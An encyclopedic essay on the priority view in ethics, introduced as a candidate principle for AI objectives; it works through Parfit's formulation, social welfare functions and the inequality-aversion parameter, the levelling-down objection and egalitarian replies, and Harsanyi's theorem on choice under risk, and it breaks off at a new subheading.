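# Prioritarianism as a candidate principle for AI objectives

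## What the priority view says

Prioritarianism, or the priority view, is the position in moral philosophy that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off the person who receives it. It is one answer to the question of how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, which arises whenever someone chooses on behalf of many people, such as a ministry drawing up a budget or engineers writing an AI system's objective. Utilitarianism, the older and better-known answer, gives equal gains equal weight, so on that view the better outcome is the one with the greater total well-being, whoever has it.

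The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the priority view its standard statement in a lecture at the University of Kansas in 1991. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995), the printed text of that lecture, begins with a case from Thomas Nagel. Nagel imagines having two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel stipulates that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. In Parfit's figures, the city leaves the healthy child at 20 and the disabled child at 10, while the suburb leaves them at 25 and 9. A utilitarian would choose the suburb because its total is 34, compared with 30 for the city. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, though he allowed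 that other considerations might outweigh this.

The figures represent each child's well-being, on a scale where equal steps are equal benefits. Someone who rises from 9 to 10 gains as much as someone who rises from 99 to 100. Parfit needs this stipulation to ask whether a benefit of the same size matters more when it goes to a person who has less. He also warns that the numbers look more precise than any real difference in well-being could be.

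A telic egalitarian, who thinks it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, can justify choosing the city by pointing to the gap between the children, which is 10 there and 16 in the suburb. Parfit offers a different reason, which he calls the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." This reason depends only on how low the disabled child's absolute level is, not on the gap. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them. He suspects that Nagel held this view, and would have thought help for the disabled child just as urgent had there been no healthy sibling. On the Priority View, there is nothing good in levelling down, which means removing inequality by making the better off worse off with no gain to anyone.

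Utilitarians often favour the poor too, because a hundred pounds usually does more for a person with little money than for a person with plenty, so moving money downwards tends to raise the sum of well-being. Parfit makes a different claim, easily confused with this one, that well-being itself has "diminishing marginal moral importance". He had already drawn the contrast in an unpublished manuscript, *On giving priority to the worse off* (1991). Both effects usually apply when money goes to a poorer person, since it buys a larger benefit and each unit of that benefit also has more moral weight.

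Utilitarianism and the priority view recommend different distributions when the worse-off person benefits less from each unit of resources. Parfit, following the economist Amartya Sen, thinks this plausible for people with certain mental illnesses, and a utilitarian must then give those people a smaller share. A prioritarian puts extra weight on whatever benefit they get. Whether that makes up for the smaller benefit depends on how large the extra weight is, which Parfit's definition doesn't specify.

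Prioritarians also have to decide whether priority depends on how badly off people are at a particular time or over their whole lives. Suppose public money could either treat a painful illness that occasionally strikes the rich or pay for seaside holidays for an equal number of poor people, and the treatment works so poorly that the holidays are the larger benefit. Someone who would still fund the treatment is giving priority to urgent need, even though the benefit is smaller and goes to people whose lives are better on the whole. Parfit does not find this absurd, but he sets it aside as a different view. Most later writers base priority on how well off a person is over a whole lifetime.

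### From the words to a formula

Parfit wrote no equation. Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug give the now usual one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025). Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the well-being levels of the people concerned. The two views then score an outcome as follows:

- utilitarianism: w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
- the priority view: g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

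A rule that turns everyone's levels into one score in this way is a social welfare function. The transformation function g always rises and always gets flatter as it rises, so a gain to anybody improves the score, but the same gain adds less when it goes to someone at a higher level.

Several conditions together commit a person to prioritarianism rather than to another rule that favours the worse off. Utilitarians and prioritarians both accept a ranking that depends only on people's well-being, counts a change as an improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses, and treats people alike, so that swapping who occupies which level of well-being makes no difference. The encyclopedia entry adds three conditions to these.

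The Pigou–Dalton principle states that an outcome improves when a fixed amount of well-being moves from a better-off person to a worse-off person and the gap between them shrinks. Take four people at 10, 2, 25 and 5. Moving three units from the person at 10 to the person at 2 gives 7, 5, 25 and 5, which is better on this principle. A utilitarian is indifferent because the total is 42 in both cases.

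Separability means that the ranking of a choice's outcomes does not depend on how well off the unaffected people are. Suppose it is better for four people all to be at 5 than for the first to be at 10, the second at 3 and the other two still at 5. Then it must also be better for the first two to be at 5 each than at 10 and 3 when the other two are at 80 and 30, because the choice does not affect those two. This condition formalizes the altitude comparison. Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better under small enough changes to everyone's levels.

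Only the priority view satisfies all these conditions. Roughly, if the trade-off between two people never depends on how a third is doing, and small changes in well-being never make the ranking of outcomes jump, then an outcome's score must be a sum with one term for each person. This result requires at least three people. Treating people alike means that the same curve relates each person's well-being to their term, and favouring gains means that the curve rises. Pigou–Dalton means that it flattens as it rises, because moving three units from a better-off person to a worse-off one increases the total only if the curve is steeper at the bottom. Without Pigou–Dalton, the curve could also be a straight line, which gives utilitarianism.

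The rival rules each break at least one of the conditions:

- **Maximin** ranks outcomes by the level of the worst-off person alone. It picks the city in Nagel's case, and would still do so if the suburb raised the healthy child to 1,000. It also sees no improvement when only better-off people gain.
- **Leximin** repairs that last defect by turning to the second-worst-off person when the worst off are level, then to the third, and so on. It violates continuity, because the smallest loss to someone at the bottom outweighs any gain to any number of people higher up.
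- **Rank-weighted rules**, also called generalised Gini rules, multiply the lowest level by the largest weight, the next lowest by a smaller one, and so on up. They violate separability, since a bystander's level can change other people's ranks and with them their weights.
- **Sufficiency rules** set a threshold and give people below it absolute priority over people above it. In the version that Adler and Holtug describe, gains below the line count as on the priority view and gains above it simply add up, so Pigou–Dalton fails among the well off and continuity fails at the line.

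One objection to rank weights is that they can make the value of a change depend on people it does not affect. Adler and Holtug imagine that Able rises from 50 to 54 and Baker falls from 100 to 90, while Rick, who lives far away from both, stays at 70. With weights of 3 for the worst off, 2 for the next and 1 for the best off, the change is an improvement because it raises the weighted total from 390 to 392. If Rick is at 10 instead, the same change makes things worse because it lowers the total from 230 to 228. Not everyone regards this as a defect. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Relative Priority* that the good of the worse off weighs more precisely because they are worse off than others, and she rejects Parfit's appeal to absolute levels.

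### How much priority

The conditions fix the general shape of g and nothing more. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, set out the family of curves that economists mostly use:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), with g(w) = log w when γ = 1.

The inequality-aversion parameter γ sets how strongly the function favours the worse off. When γ is zero, the function is utilitarian, and as γ grows it approaches leximin. A small benefit to someone at well-being level w gets a weight of w^(−γ), so a little extra well-being counts twice as much at level 10 as at level 20 when γ = 1, and four times as much when γ = 2.

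Applied to Nagel's children, the family gives these scores (the square-root row leaves out a constant factor of two, which cannot affect the ranking):

| γ | g(w) | City (20 and 10) | Suburb (25 and 9) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | w | 30 | 34 | suburb |
| 0.5 | √w | 7.63 | 8.00 | suburb |
| 1 | log w | 5.30 | 5.42 | suburb |
| 2 | −1/w | −0.1500 | −0.1511 | city |

The switch comes just under γ = 1.9. The healthy child would gain five times as much as the disabled child while living at a little over twice the level, so only a fairly steep weighting makes the disabled child's smaller gain count for more. A person can therefore fully accept the priority view and still move to the suburb. Parfit conceded that the view does not specify how much priority the worse off should get, and that large enough benefits to the better off can outweigh that priority. To decide what is large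 enough, he wrote, "we must simply use our judgement".

A less obvious choice is where to set the zero of the scale. Subtract 7 from all four of Parfit's figures, so that the city gives 13 and 3 and the suburb 18 and 2. Every gain and loss is the same as before, so the utilitarian ranking doesn't change, but the sum of the logarithms is now higher for the city, 3.66 against 3.58. Adler and Treich say explicitly that users of this family must decide which life counts as zero, and that this is a moral decision. As a person's level falls towards zero, the weight on a small benefit to them grows without limit.

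Multiplying everyone's well-being level by the same number never changes how a function in the family ranks outcomes. No other prioritarian function has this property, and Adler and Treich find it hard to see what real fact about well-being a function without it could correspond to. That seems a good reason to prefer the family, but it doesn't help determine which level of well-being counts as zero.

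Parfit's other main example, the Divided World, bears on γ in a different way. The two halves of humanity live on opposite sides of an ocean nobody has crossed, and neither knows the other exists. In one possible state, half the people are at 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 145. The unequal state has the higher average, 150 against 145, yet many people would judge it worse. Their reason cannot be envy or domination, because the two halves don't know about each other. A telic egalitarian has to hold that inequality is bad in itself, even between groups with no contact. A prioritarian need only hold that the 45 units the lower half would gain matter more than the 55 the upper half would lose.

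Whether they do weigh more again depends on γ. A convenient way to work this out is to calculate the equally distributed equivalent, the level that would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution if everyone had it. Averaging the values of g and applying the inverse of g to the result gives this level. For the logarithm, it is the square root of 100 × 200, or 141.4. Using the square root as g gives 145.7, and γ = 2 gives 133.3. The unequal world is therefore slightly better than 145 for everyone under the square root, but worse under the logarithm and γ = 2.

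The figure of 145 comes from the 2000 reprint of Parfit's *Equality or Priority?*. The earlier printing has 140, and with that figure the logarithm ranks the unequal world higher instead. The smallest γ that ranks the equal world higher is about 0.6 with 145 and about 1.2 with 140. Choosing both the equal world and the city for Nagel's children requires a γ of about 1.9 or more, provided that Parfit's zero is correct.

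### Forerunners, and the case of Rawls

Others had the idea before Parfit. The encyclopedia entry lists Paul Weirich and Larry Temkin in 1983, and Dennis McKerlie in 1984. In his notes, Parfit credits Thomas Scanlon, Joseph Raz, Harry Frankfurt and David Wiggins with similar suggestions.

Economists were using the formula even earlier, without the name. Adler and Norheim (2022), in the *Introduction* to a volume on prioritarian policy, trace it to work on measuring inequality by Serge-Christophe Kolm in 1969 and Anthony Atkinson in 1970, and to James Mirrlees's 1971 paper on income tax. The γ family and the equally distributed equivalent both come from Atkinson, who applied them to incomes. But a curve that flattens as income rises may reflect only the diminishing usefulness of money. It expresses the priority view only when its inputs are well-being levels, which is how Adler and Norheim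 use it.

The best-known principle that favours the worst off is John Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), under which social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. In an appendix to the lecture, Parfit reads it as an extreme form of the priority view that gives the worst off absolute priority. This reading needs some qualification, because Rawls applies the principle only to the basic structure of society and to a representative member of the worst-off group, and he combines it with principles of equal liberty and opportunity.

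Parfit's test is a case where some people could become better off, nobody would lose, and none of the gain could go to the worst off. A prioritarian must welcome the change. Rawls gives three incompatible answers within a few pages. In one passage he prefers equality, in a diagram he treats the two outcomes as equally good, as maximin does, and in a remark about efficiency he implies that the gain is an improvement, as leximin does. Parfit takes the last to be Rawls's real view. The people in Rawls's thought experiment choose principles without knowing their own place in society, and they want to be as well off as possible, with no interest in how well off others are.

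Even so, Parfit doubts that the priority view alone could support absolute priority for the worst off. If it does not matter how people compare with one another, it is hard to see why the smallest benefit to the worst-off group should count for infinitely more than a large benefit to everybody else. He thinks the explanation has to appeal to equality, along lines Brian Barry suggested. That argument starts from equal shares, on the ground that nobody deserves their natural talents, and allows departures from equality only where they are not worse for those who end up with least. This gives the worst off a veto, which amounts to absolute priority.

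## The levelling-down objection and the egalitarian reply

Parfit offered the priority view partly for people who can no longer believe that inequality is bad in itself. To show what they are giving up, he distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians believe inequality makes an outcome worse wherever it occurs and whatever caused it. Deontic egalitarians believe people should sometimes aim for equality for some other moral reason, for instance because everyone has a right to an equal share. They object to an inequality only if it came about through wrongdoing.

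Suppose a person agrees that some goods ought to be shared equally, but before they can hand them out, a gust of wind scatters the goods so that some people get more than others. A telic egalitarian has a reason to redistribute them. A deontic egalitarian may have none, since no one has treated anyone unfairly.

Most telic egalitarians value well-being as well as equality, and have to trade one off against the other. A pure egalitarian, who values only equality, would be indifferent between everyone being well off and everyone being equally badly off. Parfit compares three outcomes: everyone at 150, half at 199 and half at 200, and half at 101 and half at 200. A pure egalitarian ranks the first highest. A utilitarian ranks it lowest, because the other two have averages of 199.5 and 150.5. Most people who hold both values would rank it between the other two.

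The important division among these pluralists concerns changes in which some people gain and nobody loses. Strong egalitarians think the resulting inequality can make the outcome worse on balance. Moderates think it makes the outcome worse in one respect, but that the gains always outweigh this. Critics have dismissed the moderate view as trivial, but Parfit defends it on the ground that when nobody loses, inequality can grow a great deal only if some people gain a great deal, so it is no coincidence that the gains outweigh the inequality. In other cases a moderate can still put equality first, for example by preferring everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200, although the better off would gain more than three times what the worse off would lose.

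### The argument and its targets

The levelling-down objection runs as follows:

1. If inequality is in itself bad, its removal is in one respect an improvement, however it comes about.
2. Levelling down removes inequality and benefits no one.
3. What benefits no one is in no respect an improvement.
4. So inequality is not in itself bad.

In Parfit's most vivid case, the telic view implies that it would be in one way better to blind the sighted by removing their eyes, even with no transplant and no gain to those who are already blind. By contrast, he is inclined to think that a policy of transplanting one eye from each sighted newborn to a blind twin would be justified, because the blind twin gains. Some telic egalitarians might limit their concern to inequality in resources, which would exclude eyes. They would still have to welcome, in one respect, a natural disaster that destroyed the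 extra wealth of the rich and helped nobody.

The objection is to the claim that blinding people for the sake of equality has anything in its favour, and moderate egalitarians make that claim as much as strong egalitarians do. Replying that blinding people would be wrong, or that the result would be worse all things considered, does not answer the objection, because any telic egalitarian who also values well-being agrees with that and still makes the claim.

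Deontic egalitarians need not claim that levelling down is in any way better. They can hold that we have reason to remove an inequality only when doing so benefits the worse off. But they have no ground for criticising the inequality in the Divided World, where neither half has wronged the other.

The priority view avoids the levelling-down objection because its sum has no term for inequality between people. Blinding the sighted would lower some people's well-being and raise no one's, so on this view it would not be better in any respect.

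Parfit judged that the objection has "great force" but is not decisive. He doubts the third premise, which he calls the Person-affecting Claim. Many people think it bad if a murderer escapes the punishment he deserves, even when punishing him would do nobody any good. Parfit himself rejects retribution, but because he doubts that anyone has the kind of free will it requires. If that kind of freedom made sense, he thinks, "it would be good for no one" would be a poor argument against punishment, and it is hard to see why it should be a better one against equality. He concludes that the third premise is less convincing than the objection itself and cannot strengthen it. The objection then rests only on the judgement about blinding, and someone who doesn't share that judgement has no further argument to answer.

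### Must an improvement be good for someone?

Larry Temkin rejects the levelling-down objection in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than a world where everyone is. He would not blind anybody, because "Equality is not all that matters." But he thinks undeserved inequality is unfair, and that unfairness is bad whether or not it is bad for anyone.

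Temkin believes the objection is persuasive mainly because of its third premise, taken as the claim that one situation cannot be worse or better than another in any respect unless it is worse or better for someone. He calls this the Slogan and attacks it with counterexamples. In one, saints and sinners each get the afterlife they deserve. In an alternative afterlife, nobody fares worse than in the first, but the sinners fare better than the saints. Most people would find something bad about the alternative, though it is worse for no one.

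The philosopher John Broome replied that sinners faring better than saints is worse for someone, because suffering an injustice is bad for the saints. Temkin answers that the saints might live in a separate heaven and know nothing of the sinners. He also imagines a case with only sinners, who fare better than even saints would deserve. Broome sees no injustice there, because he thinks desert settles only how people should fare relative to one another. Temkin thinks desert also has an absolute side, as in the belief that a punishment can be too severe for the crime.

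Broome's reply creates a further problem for anyone who wants to use the Slogan against equality. If an injustice can harm saints who never notice it, a telic egalitarian can say that inequality harms the worse off in the same unnoticed way, so levelling down does benefit someone. Parfit blocks this move by arguing that although it is bad for me that I am not as well off as other people, it is not bad for me that they are that well off if they have no effect on me.

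Temkin's other counterexample is the non-identity problem, which Parfit had raised in earlier work. Suppose one generation can either use up its resources and have children now, or conserve resources and have children a few years later. The later children would be different people, because they would be conceived from different eggs and sperm. If the parents consume, their children will have worse lives than the later children would have had. Yet nobody is worse off, because the parents gain and the children they have would not otherwise exist. The Slogan therefore implies that consuming is in no respect worse than conserving, which Temkin thinks is surely wrong.

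Nils Holtug has given two replies, both set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote. One widens the principle so that an outcome can be better because it is better for people who would exist only in that outcome. If the later children are born, their existence is good for them, so conserving can be better. Levelling down still benefits nobody, so the objection survives. The reply requires that existing can be better for a person than never existing, which Broome and others dispute. It also does not resolve the case of the sinners, because the same people exist in both outcomes and the wide principle then gives the same answer as the narrow one.

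Holtug's other reply relies on cases instead of the principle. In one case, four people are at (1, 1, 5, 5) in the first outcome and (3, 7, 10, 15) in the second. Everyone is worse off in the first, including those at the bottom. Holtug asks whether a concern with distribution, which is surely at its core a concern for the worse off, could count the first outcome as better in any respect.

The case applies to fewer egalitarians than it seems to. The largest gap is 4 in the first outcome and 12 in the second, but relative to the average level, the gaps are larger in the first. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of relative inequality, is 0.33 for the first outcome and 0.28 for the second. Only an egalitarian who measures inequality by absolute gaps has to say that the first is more equal. Temkin appears to be one, because he thinks inequality is worse between people at 2,000 and 1,000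 than between people at 20 and 10. But he can answer as he did about blindness, that the plight of the worse off is one concern and unfairness is another, which leaves neither side with an argument that would persuade the other.

Ingmar Persson has turned the objection against the priority view. As Temkin restates the argument, someone drawn to the Slogan believes that outcomes get better by getting better for people, and should therefore believe that the size of an improvement matches the size of the benefit. Prioritarians deny this, since on their view the same benefit improves the outcome more when a worse-off person gets it, but the extra improvement is not good for anybody.

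Temkin grants that, strictly speaking, the priority view avoids the objection. Prioritarians never count a change as an improvement in any respect unless it benefits somebody, though they hold that the improvement can be larger than the benefit. But Persson's argument does weaken a common motive for preferring priority to equality, the thought that all value must be value for someone. A person with that motive has reason to be a utilitarian rather than a prioritarian.

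### Equality valued for its effects

O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, agrees with critics of the telic view that equality "in itself" is a merely arithmetic goal whose value is hard to grasp. He thinks inequality is bad because it marks some people as inferior, puts them in the power of others, weakens their self-respect, encourages servility and spoils fraternal relations. He calls this Non-Intrinsic egalitarianism. It differs from deontic egalitarianism because it counts these effects as bad even when an earthquake or a famine produced the inequality. It is also not telic in Parfit's sense, and it gives no egalitarian reason to object to the Divided World, where neither half can dominate the other or look down on it.

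O'Neill's response to levelling down depends on what the change brings about. In one case, a class-ridden society with half its people at 100 and half at 150 becomes a society of equals with everyone at 99. In any realistic version, somebody gains in some way, such as in self-respect, while losing overall, so the second premise is false. If nobody gained in any way, O'Neill would reject the third premise instead. He would still see something good in the change, because he thinks relations between equals have a value beyond their value to particular people. The only case in which he sees nothing good is one where everyone falls to 75 and two groups take turns oppressing each other, because well-being is then equal but the change brings none of the things that make equality worth having.

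O'Neill also argues that the levelling-down objection applies to deontic egalitarians. If justice gives people a duty to promote equality, they can have a reason to do something that leaves everybody worse off, which sounds at least as absurd as the telic claim. Parfit's deontic egalitarian avoids this by recognising a reason to promote equality only when doing so benefits the worse off. O'Neill thinks this view is egalitarian only in a weakened sense, but that is an objection to calling it egalitarian, and the view is still consistent.

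O'Neill recommends holding both his position and the priority view. A prioritarian formula can easily include much of what he cares about, since a loss of self-respect lowers a person's well-being. But he also values equal relations beyond their effect on anyone's well-being, and a formula whose only inputs are well-being levels can't include that value.

### Whether relative position matters

The levelling-down objection concerns only one way of caring about how people compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts a case from Temkin that tests whether such comparisons matter without levelling anyone down. Space travellers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. In the first version, the inhabitants are much better off than people on every other planet, and in the second, they are much worse off. They are equally well off in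 both versions and would gain the same amount from the asteroid. Temkin thinks the travellers should be willing to make a larger sacrifice in the second version. Prioritarians cannot agree, because they accept separability and the choice does not affect the other planets.

Prioritarians can say that in the first version the travellers can regret that the asteroid cannot go to a poorer planet instead. This explains why the two versions seem different, but it does not explain the judgement about how much the travellers should sacrifice, and prioritarians have to reject that judgement.

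Parfit's Egyptology argument supports the opposite conclusion. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he objected that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, makes the case for having a child depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The same objection applies to any view that lets unaffected people count. Under the rank weights discussed above, the same change for Able and Baker was an improvement or a loss depending on how well off the remote Rick was. If Rick had lived in ancient Egypt, someone choosing for Able and Baker would need to find out how well off he had been.

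Comparisons seem to matter most between people who share a society. Temkin observes, in a passage Buchak cites, that a typical poor person in the United States moves us because she is worse off than those around her, since she is well off by historical standards. The effects on status and self-respect that O'Neill describes could explain that reaction, and a prioritarian can count many of them as losses of well-being. These effects cannot explain the asteroid case if the planets have no contact, so that case is better evidence that relative position matters in itself, though intuitions about it are likely to be the least firm.

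Buchak's relative priority is a middle position. She agrees with prioritarians that inequality is not bad in itself, and with egalitarians that it matters how people compare. She argues that a person's well-being has the same value whatever other people have, but counts for more in the overall good when that person is among the worst off. Similarly, a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, but no link gets weaker because its neighbours are strong, and nobody values an even spread of strengths for its own sake. Her view avoids the levelling-down objection because every loss lowers the weighted total, and reducing inequality is not a separate improvement.

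Her rule also does not need a zero point on the scale of well-being. Subtracting 7 from every figure in Nagel's case changed the verdict under the logarithm, but it does not change the verdict under rank weights. With rank weights, the city is the better choice whenever the worse-off child counts for more than five times as much as the other.

Buchak answers the Egyptology argument by saying that overall good is always the good of some particular group. Rick's level is irrelevant to what is better for Able and Baker, but relevant to what is better for all three, because he is one of them and his level determines which of them is worst off. She accepts the drawback that a person deciding what to do must first decide whether to bring about the good of the people affected, of a country, or of humanity. Under separability that question does not arise in this form, since adding unaffected people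 to the group never changes which outcome is better.

### The same ranking for different reasons

The decomposition theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes, narrows the dispute. By this theorem, any ranking based on well-being levels can be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality if it satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle and continuity, as all prioritarian rankings do.

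One simple measure of this kind is the gap between the average level and the equally distributed equivalent, multiplied by the number of people. In the Divided World, with half at 100 and half at 200, the penalty for inequality under the logarithm is 150 minus 141.4, or 8.6 per person. The equal world has no penalty and still ranks higher. An egalitarian who measured inequality this way would agree with this prioritarian about every pair of outcomes with the same population.

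Persson's charge applies more sharply here. If the better-off half of the Divided World is brought down to 100, the penalty falls from 8.6 to zero, so on the rewritten priority view levelling down is an improvement in one respect. Buchak notes that prioritarians who understand their view this way are open to the objection. But a prioritarian can reply that the penalty is just the remainder from a subtraction and deny that it represents anything of value. The objection then depends entirely on the reasons a person gives for a ranking. A moderate egalitarian and a prioritarian with the same ranking would both refuse to level down by blinding anyone, and would disagree only about whether doing so would be better in any respect.

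Buchak thinks such differences still matter, because people decide which ranking to accept partly by asking what is valuable, and someone who rejects the egalitarian reason for a ranking may accept it for another. Some egalitarians also still disagree with prioritarians about the ranking itself, despite the theorem. The penalty just constructed shrinks as people become better off, and is only 1.1 for the same gap of 100 between people at 1,100 and 1,200. Anyone who thinks that gap is equally unfair at every level will rank some outcomes differently. So will Temkin and Buchak, who let the wellbeing of unaffected people influence the ranking. Their disagreement with prioritarians changes what people should choose, since whether to help Able at Baker's expense can then depend on how well off Rick is.

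## Utilitarian objections and choice under uncertainty

An egalitarian and a prioritarian can accept the same ranking of outcomes and differ only in their reasons for it. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, raises a more basic doubt about whether prioritarianism is intelligible. The prioritarian formula adds up g(w) for each person, where w is the person's well-being. Someone who instead calls g(w) well-being can read the same formula as a sum of well-being, which turns the priority view into utilitarianism.

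For example, if g is the square root, people at 4, 9 and 16 on the old scale are at 2, 3 and 4 on the new one. A prioritarian using the old scale would say that rising from 9 to 16 is a larger benefit than rising from 4 to 9, but that both matter equally. A utilitarian using the new scale would say that they matter equally because they are the same size. The prioritarian and the utilitarian always agree about which outcome is better.

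The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two scales imply different things about people's lives. On the old scale, the person who starts at 9 gains more, and on the new one both people gain the same, so at most one scale can be right. A theorist has to decide which scale, if either, is right before ranking outcomes morally, instead of choosing a scale to fit the ranking. The right scale would have to compare people's levels of well-being and the sizes of their gains and losses, both within one life and between lives. It would also have to be plausible as an account of well-being to someone with no opinion yet about whether the worse off should get priority.

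In *Lessons from economics*, Broome asks what it means for one quantity of well-being to be greater than another. He thinks a plausible answer is that the greater quantity counts for more when the two are weighed against each other. On that account, a smaller benefit can't count for more than a larger one, so prioritarians need a different account, which is hard to supply.

Prioritarianism needs a scale of well-being that is independent of any moral ranking. *Antiprioritarianism* (Greaves 2015) distinguishes two ways prioritarians have responded to this requirement. Primitivist prioritarians take the quantity of well-being as a basic notion. Technical prioritarians use von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a scale constructed from preferences between gambles. The technical scale meets the requirement, but using it exposes prioritarians to the most serious utilitarian argument against them.

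### A gamble and its outcomes

The encyclopedia entry illustrates the problem with two people, Carlie and Dave. A gamble gives one of them a well-being of 80 and the other 20, with an even chance of each arrangement. The alternative is a certain 50 for both. If we assume for now that a prospect is as good for a person as their expected well-being (the average of their possible levels, weighted by probability), the gamble is worth 50 to each of them.

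Prioritarians must accept, by the Pigou–Dalton principle, that 50 each is better than 80 and 20, so the certain option has the better outcome whichever way the gamble turns out. Under the principle of state dominance, an option with a better outcome in every possible case is the better option, so 50 each for certain is better than the gamble. But the two options are equally good for Carlie and equally good for Dave, so ex ante Pareto implies that they are equally good overall.

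The conflict gets worse if the certain option falls slightly, say to 48 each. The scores below use the square root as g.

| Option | Sum of square roots, however the gamble turns out | Expected well-being of each person |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble on 80 and 20 | 13.42 | 50 |
| 50 each for certain | 14.14 | 50 |
| 48 each for certain | 13.86 | 48 |

A prioritarian who chooses 48 each makes everyone worse off in expectation, while one who chooses the gamble is certain to get an outcome that is worse by the prioritarian's own ranking. With the square root, this conflict arises for any guaranteed level between 45 and 50, and with the logarithm for any between 40 and 50. Every prioritarian function has some such range, because a small enough reduction from 50 cannot cancel the advantage of equality. Utilitarians avoid the conflict because the gamble gives a total of 100 however it turns out, against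 96 for the guaranteed option, and also gives each person the better prospect.

Ex post prioritarians apply g to the levels people end up with, add up the results in each possible outcome, and then average the totals, weighted by probability. They choose 48 each, which violates ex ante Pareto. Ex ante prioritarians apply g to each person's expected level and then add. They score the gamble at 14.14 and choose it, which violates state dominance. They choose it only because they don't know who would get the 80, since finding out would make them switch to 48 each, whoever it was.

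The ex ante version is attractive because it can value fair chances. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, imagines that Jack and Jill will both die at 40 unless treated, and that doctors can save only one of them, who will then live to 80. The outcome is equally good whoever lives, so an ex post prioritarian sees no reason to toss a coin. An ex ante prioritarian favors the toss because it gives each of them a life expectancy of 60, instead of 80 for one and 40 for the other. Parfit agrees that the doctors ought to toss the coin.

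A third rule replaces each possible outcome with its equally distributed equivalent and averages those. It also satisfies state dominance and violates ex ante Pareto, but it ranks gambles by expected well-being whenever everybody is sure to be at the same level as everybody else. However, people whom the choice is certain not to affect can change the ranking, which leaves this rule open to the Egyptology argument.

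### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that puts this conflict in a general form. In Broome's version it has three premises:

1. The ranking of prospects by how good they are for a given person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
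3. Ex ante Pareto holds.

The axioms guarantee a scale, called utility, on which a better prospect always has a higher average. Harsanyi concludes that overall goodness is then the sum of each person's utility. Ex post prioritarians who measure prospects by expected well-being reject the third premise, while ex ante prioritarians reject the second.

The theorem leads to utilitarianism only if we also assume that utility rises linearly with well-being, as we did above for Carlie and Dave. Broome calls this assumption Bernoulli's Hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli, and finds it unattractive on its face. If the goodness of a day depended on the hours someone spent thinking about philosophy, the hypothesis would imply that one hour for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of two hours or none. Quite plausibly the certain hour is better, because risk to well-being is itself bad for a person.

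If risk is bad in this way, each further gain in well-being adds less utility, and a sum of such utilities is the prioritarian formula. Adler and Holtug (2025) state in *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* that if Harsanyi's other premises hold, people are treated alike, and the value of prospects follows a flattening curve, then the ranking is prioritarian with that curve as g. Broome therefore regards the theorem as by far the strongest argument for prioritarianism, since it supports separability without relying on the levelling-down objection.

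Suppose that a prospect's value for a person is the average of the square roots of their possible levels. The gamble on 80 and 20 is worth only as much to Carlie and to Dave as a certain 45. A certain 48 is better for both of them, so an ex post prioritarian who uses the square root can choose it without violating ex ante Pareto. A utilitarian would violate ex ante Pareto by choosing the gamble, which still has the larger total.

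This works only if the curve for risk is the same as the moral curve. If people's prospects followed the logarithm, the gamble would be worth 40 to each person, and a certain 42 would be better for both. A prioritarian using the square root would still prefer the gamble, and so would a utilitarian, so both would violate ex ante Pareto.

Requiring inequality to be exactly as bad as risk is odd, because inequality raises questions of fairness between people and a risk that one person faces alone does not. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1951 to letting people's tastes for gambling govern the distribution of income. But Broome thinks the match between the two also gives Harsanyi some support. If the same utilities determine how to weigh a person's possible gains against her possible losses and her gains against other people's losses, it becomes more plausible that utility measures well-being.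 Prioritarians can reject that inference, but they still need to explain what well-being is if it is not utility.

Harsanyi's other argument for utilitarianism uses a veil of ignorance, an imagined choice by someone who has an equal chance of being anybody in a society. If she values prospects by expected well-being, she will choose the society with the highest average well-being, which for a fixed population also has the highest total. This argument also relies on Bernoulli's Hypothesis. A chooser for whom risk to well-being is bad can rank societies as a prioritarian does. Buchak's chooser gives extra weight to the worst possibilities, so she weights people's well-being by their rank from worst off to best off.

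Parfit rejects this use of the veil altogether. Self-interest combined with impartiality is already close to utilitarianism, so he thinks the argument assumes most of what it is meant to prove. A person who bears a great burden so that many better-off people can have small benefits may reasonably object that the gamble she would have taken behind a veil does not settle whether it was wrong to burden her.

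Prioritarians who accept Bernoulli's Hypothesis can point out that other views have the same problem. The argument about Carlie and Dave relied only on the judgement that 50 each is better than 80 and 20. Anyone who accepts leximin, rank weights or any egalitarian ranking that satisfies Pigou–Dalton must therefore also choose between state dominance and ex ante Pareto. Utilitarians avoid this choice because they judge 50 each to be exactly as good as 80 and 20. But they can accept all this and conclude that Pigou–Dalton is the principle to give up.

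Parfit instead denies that violating ex ante Pareto is a mistake. In his example, one of two men, Tom and Ted, is at 10 and the other is at 80, and each is equally likely to be the worse off. One act raises whoever is at 10 to 20, and another raises whoever is at 80 to 91. The second act gives both men the better prospect, 50.5 against 50, but everyone knows that it will be worse for whichever man is very badly off. Parfit thinks that if helping that man would be right when we knew who he was, it can't become wrong because we don't know. This seems a good answer when somebody is certain to end up badly off, but it less obviously applies when a single person faces all the possibilities.

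### When only one person is at risk

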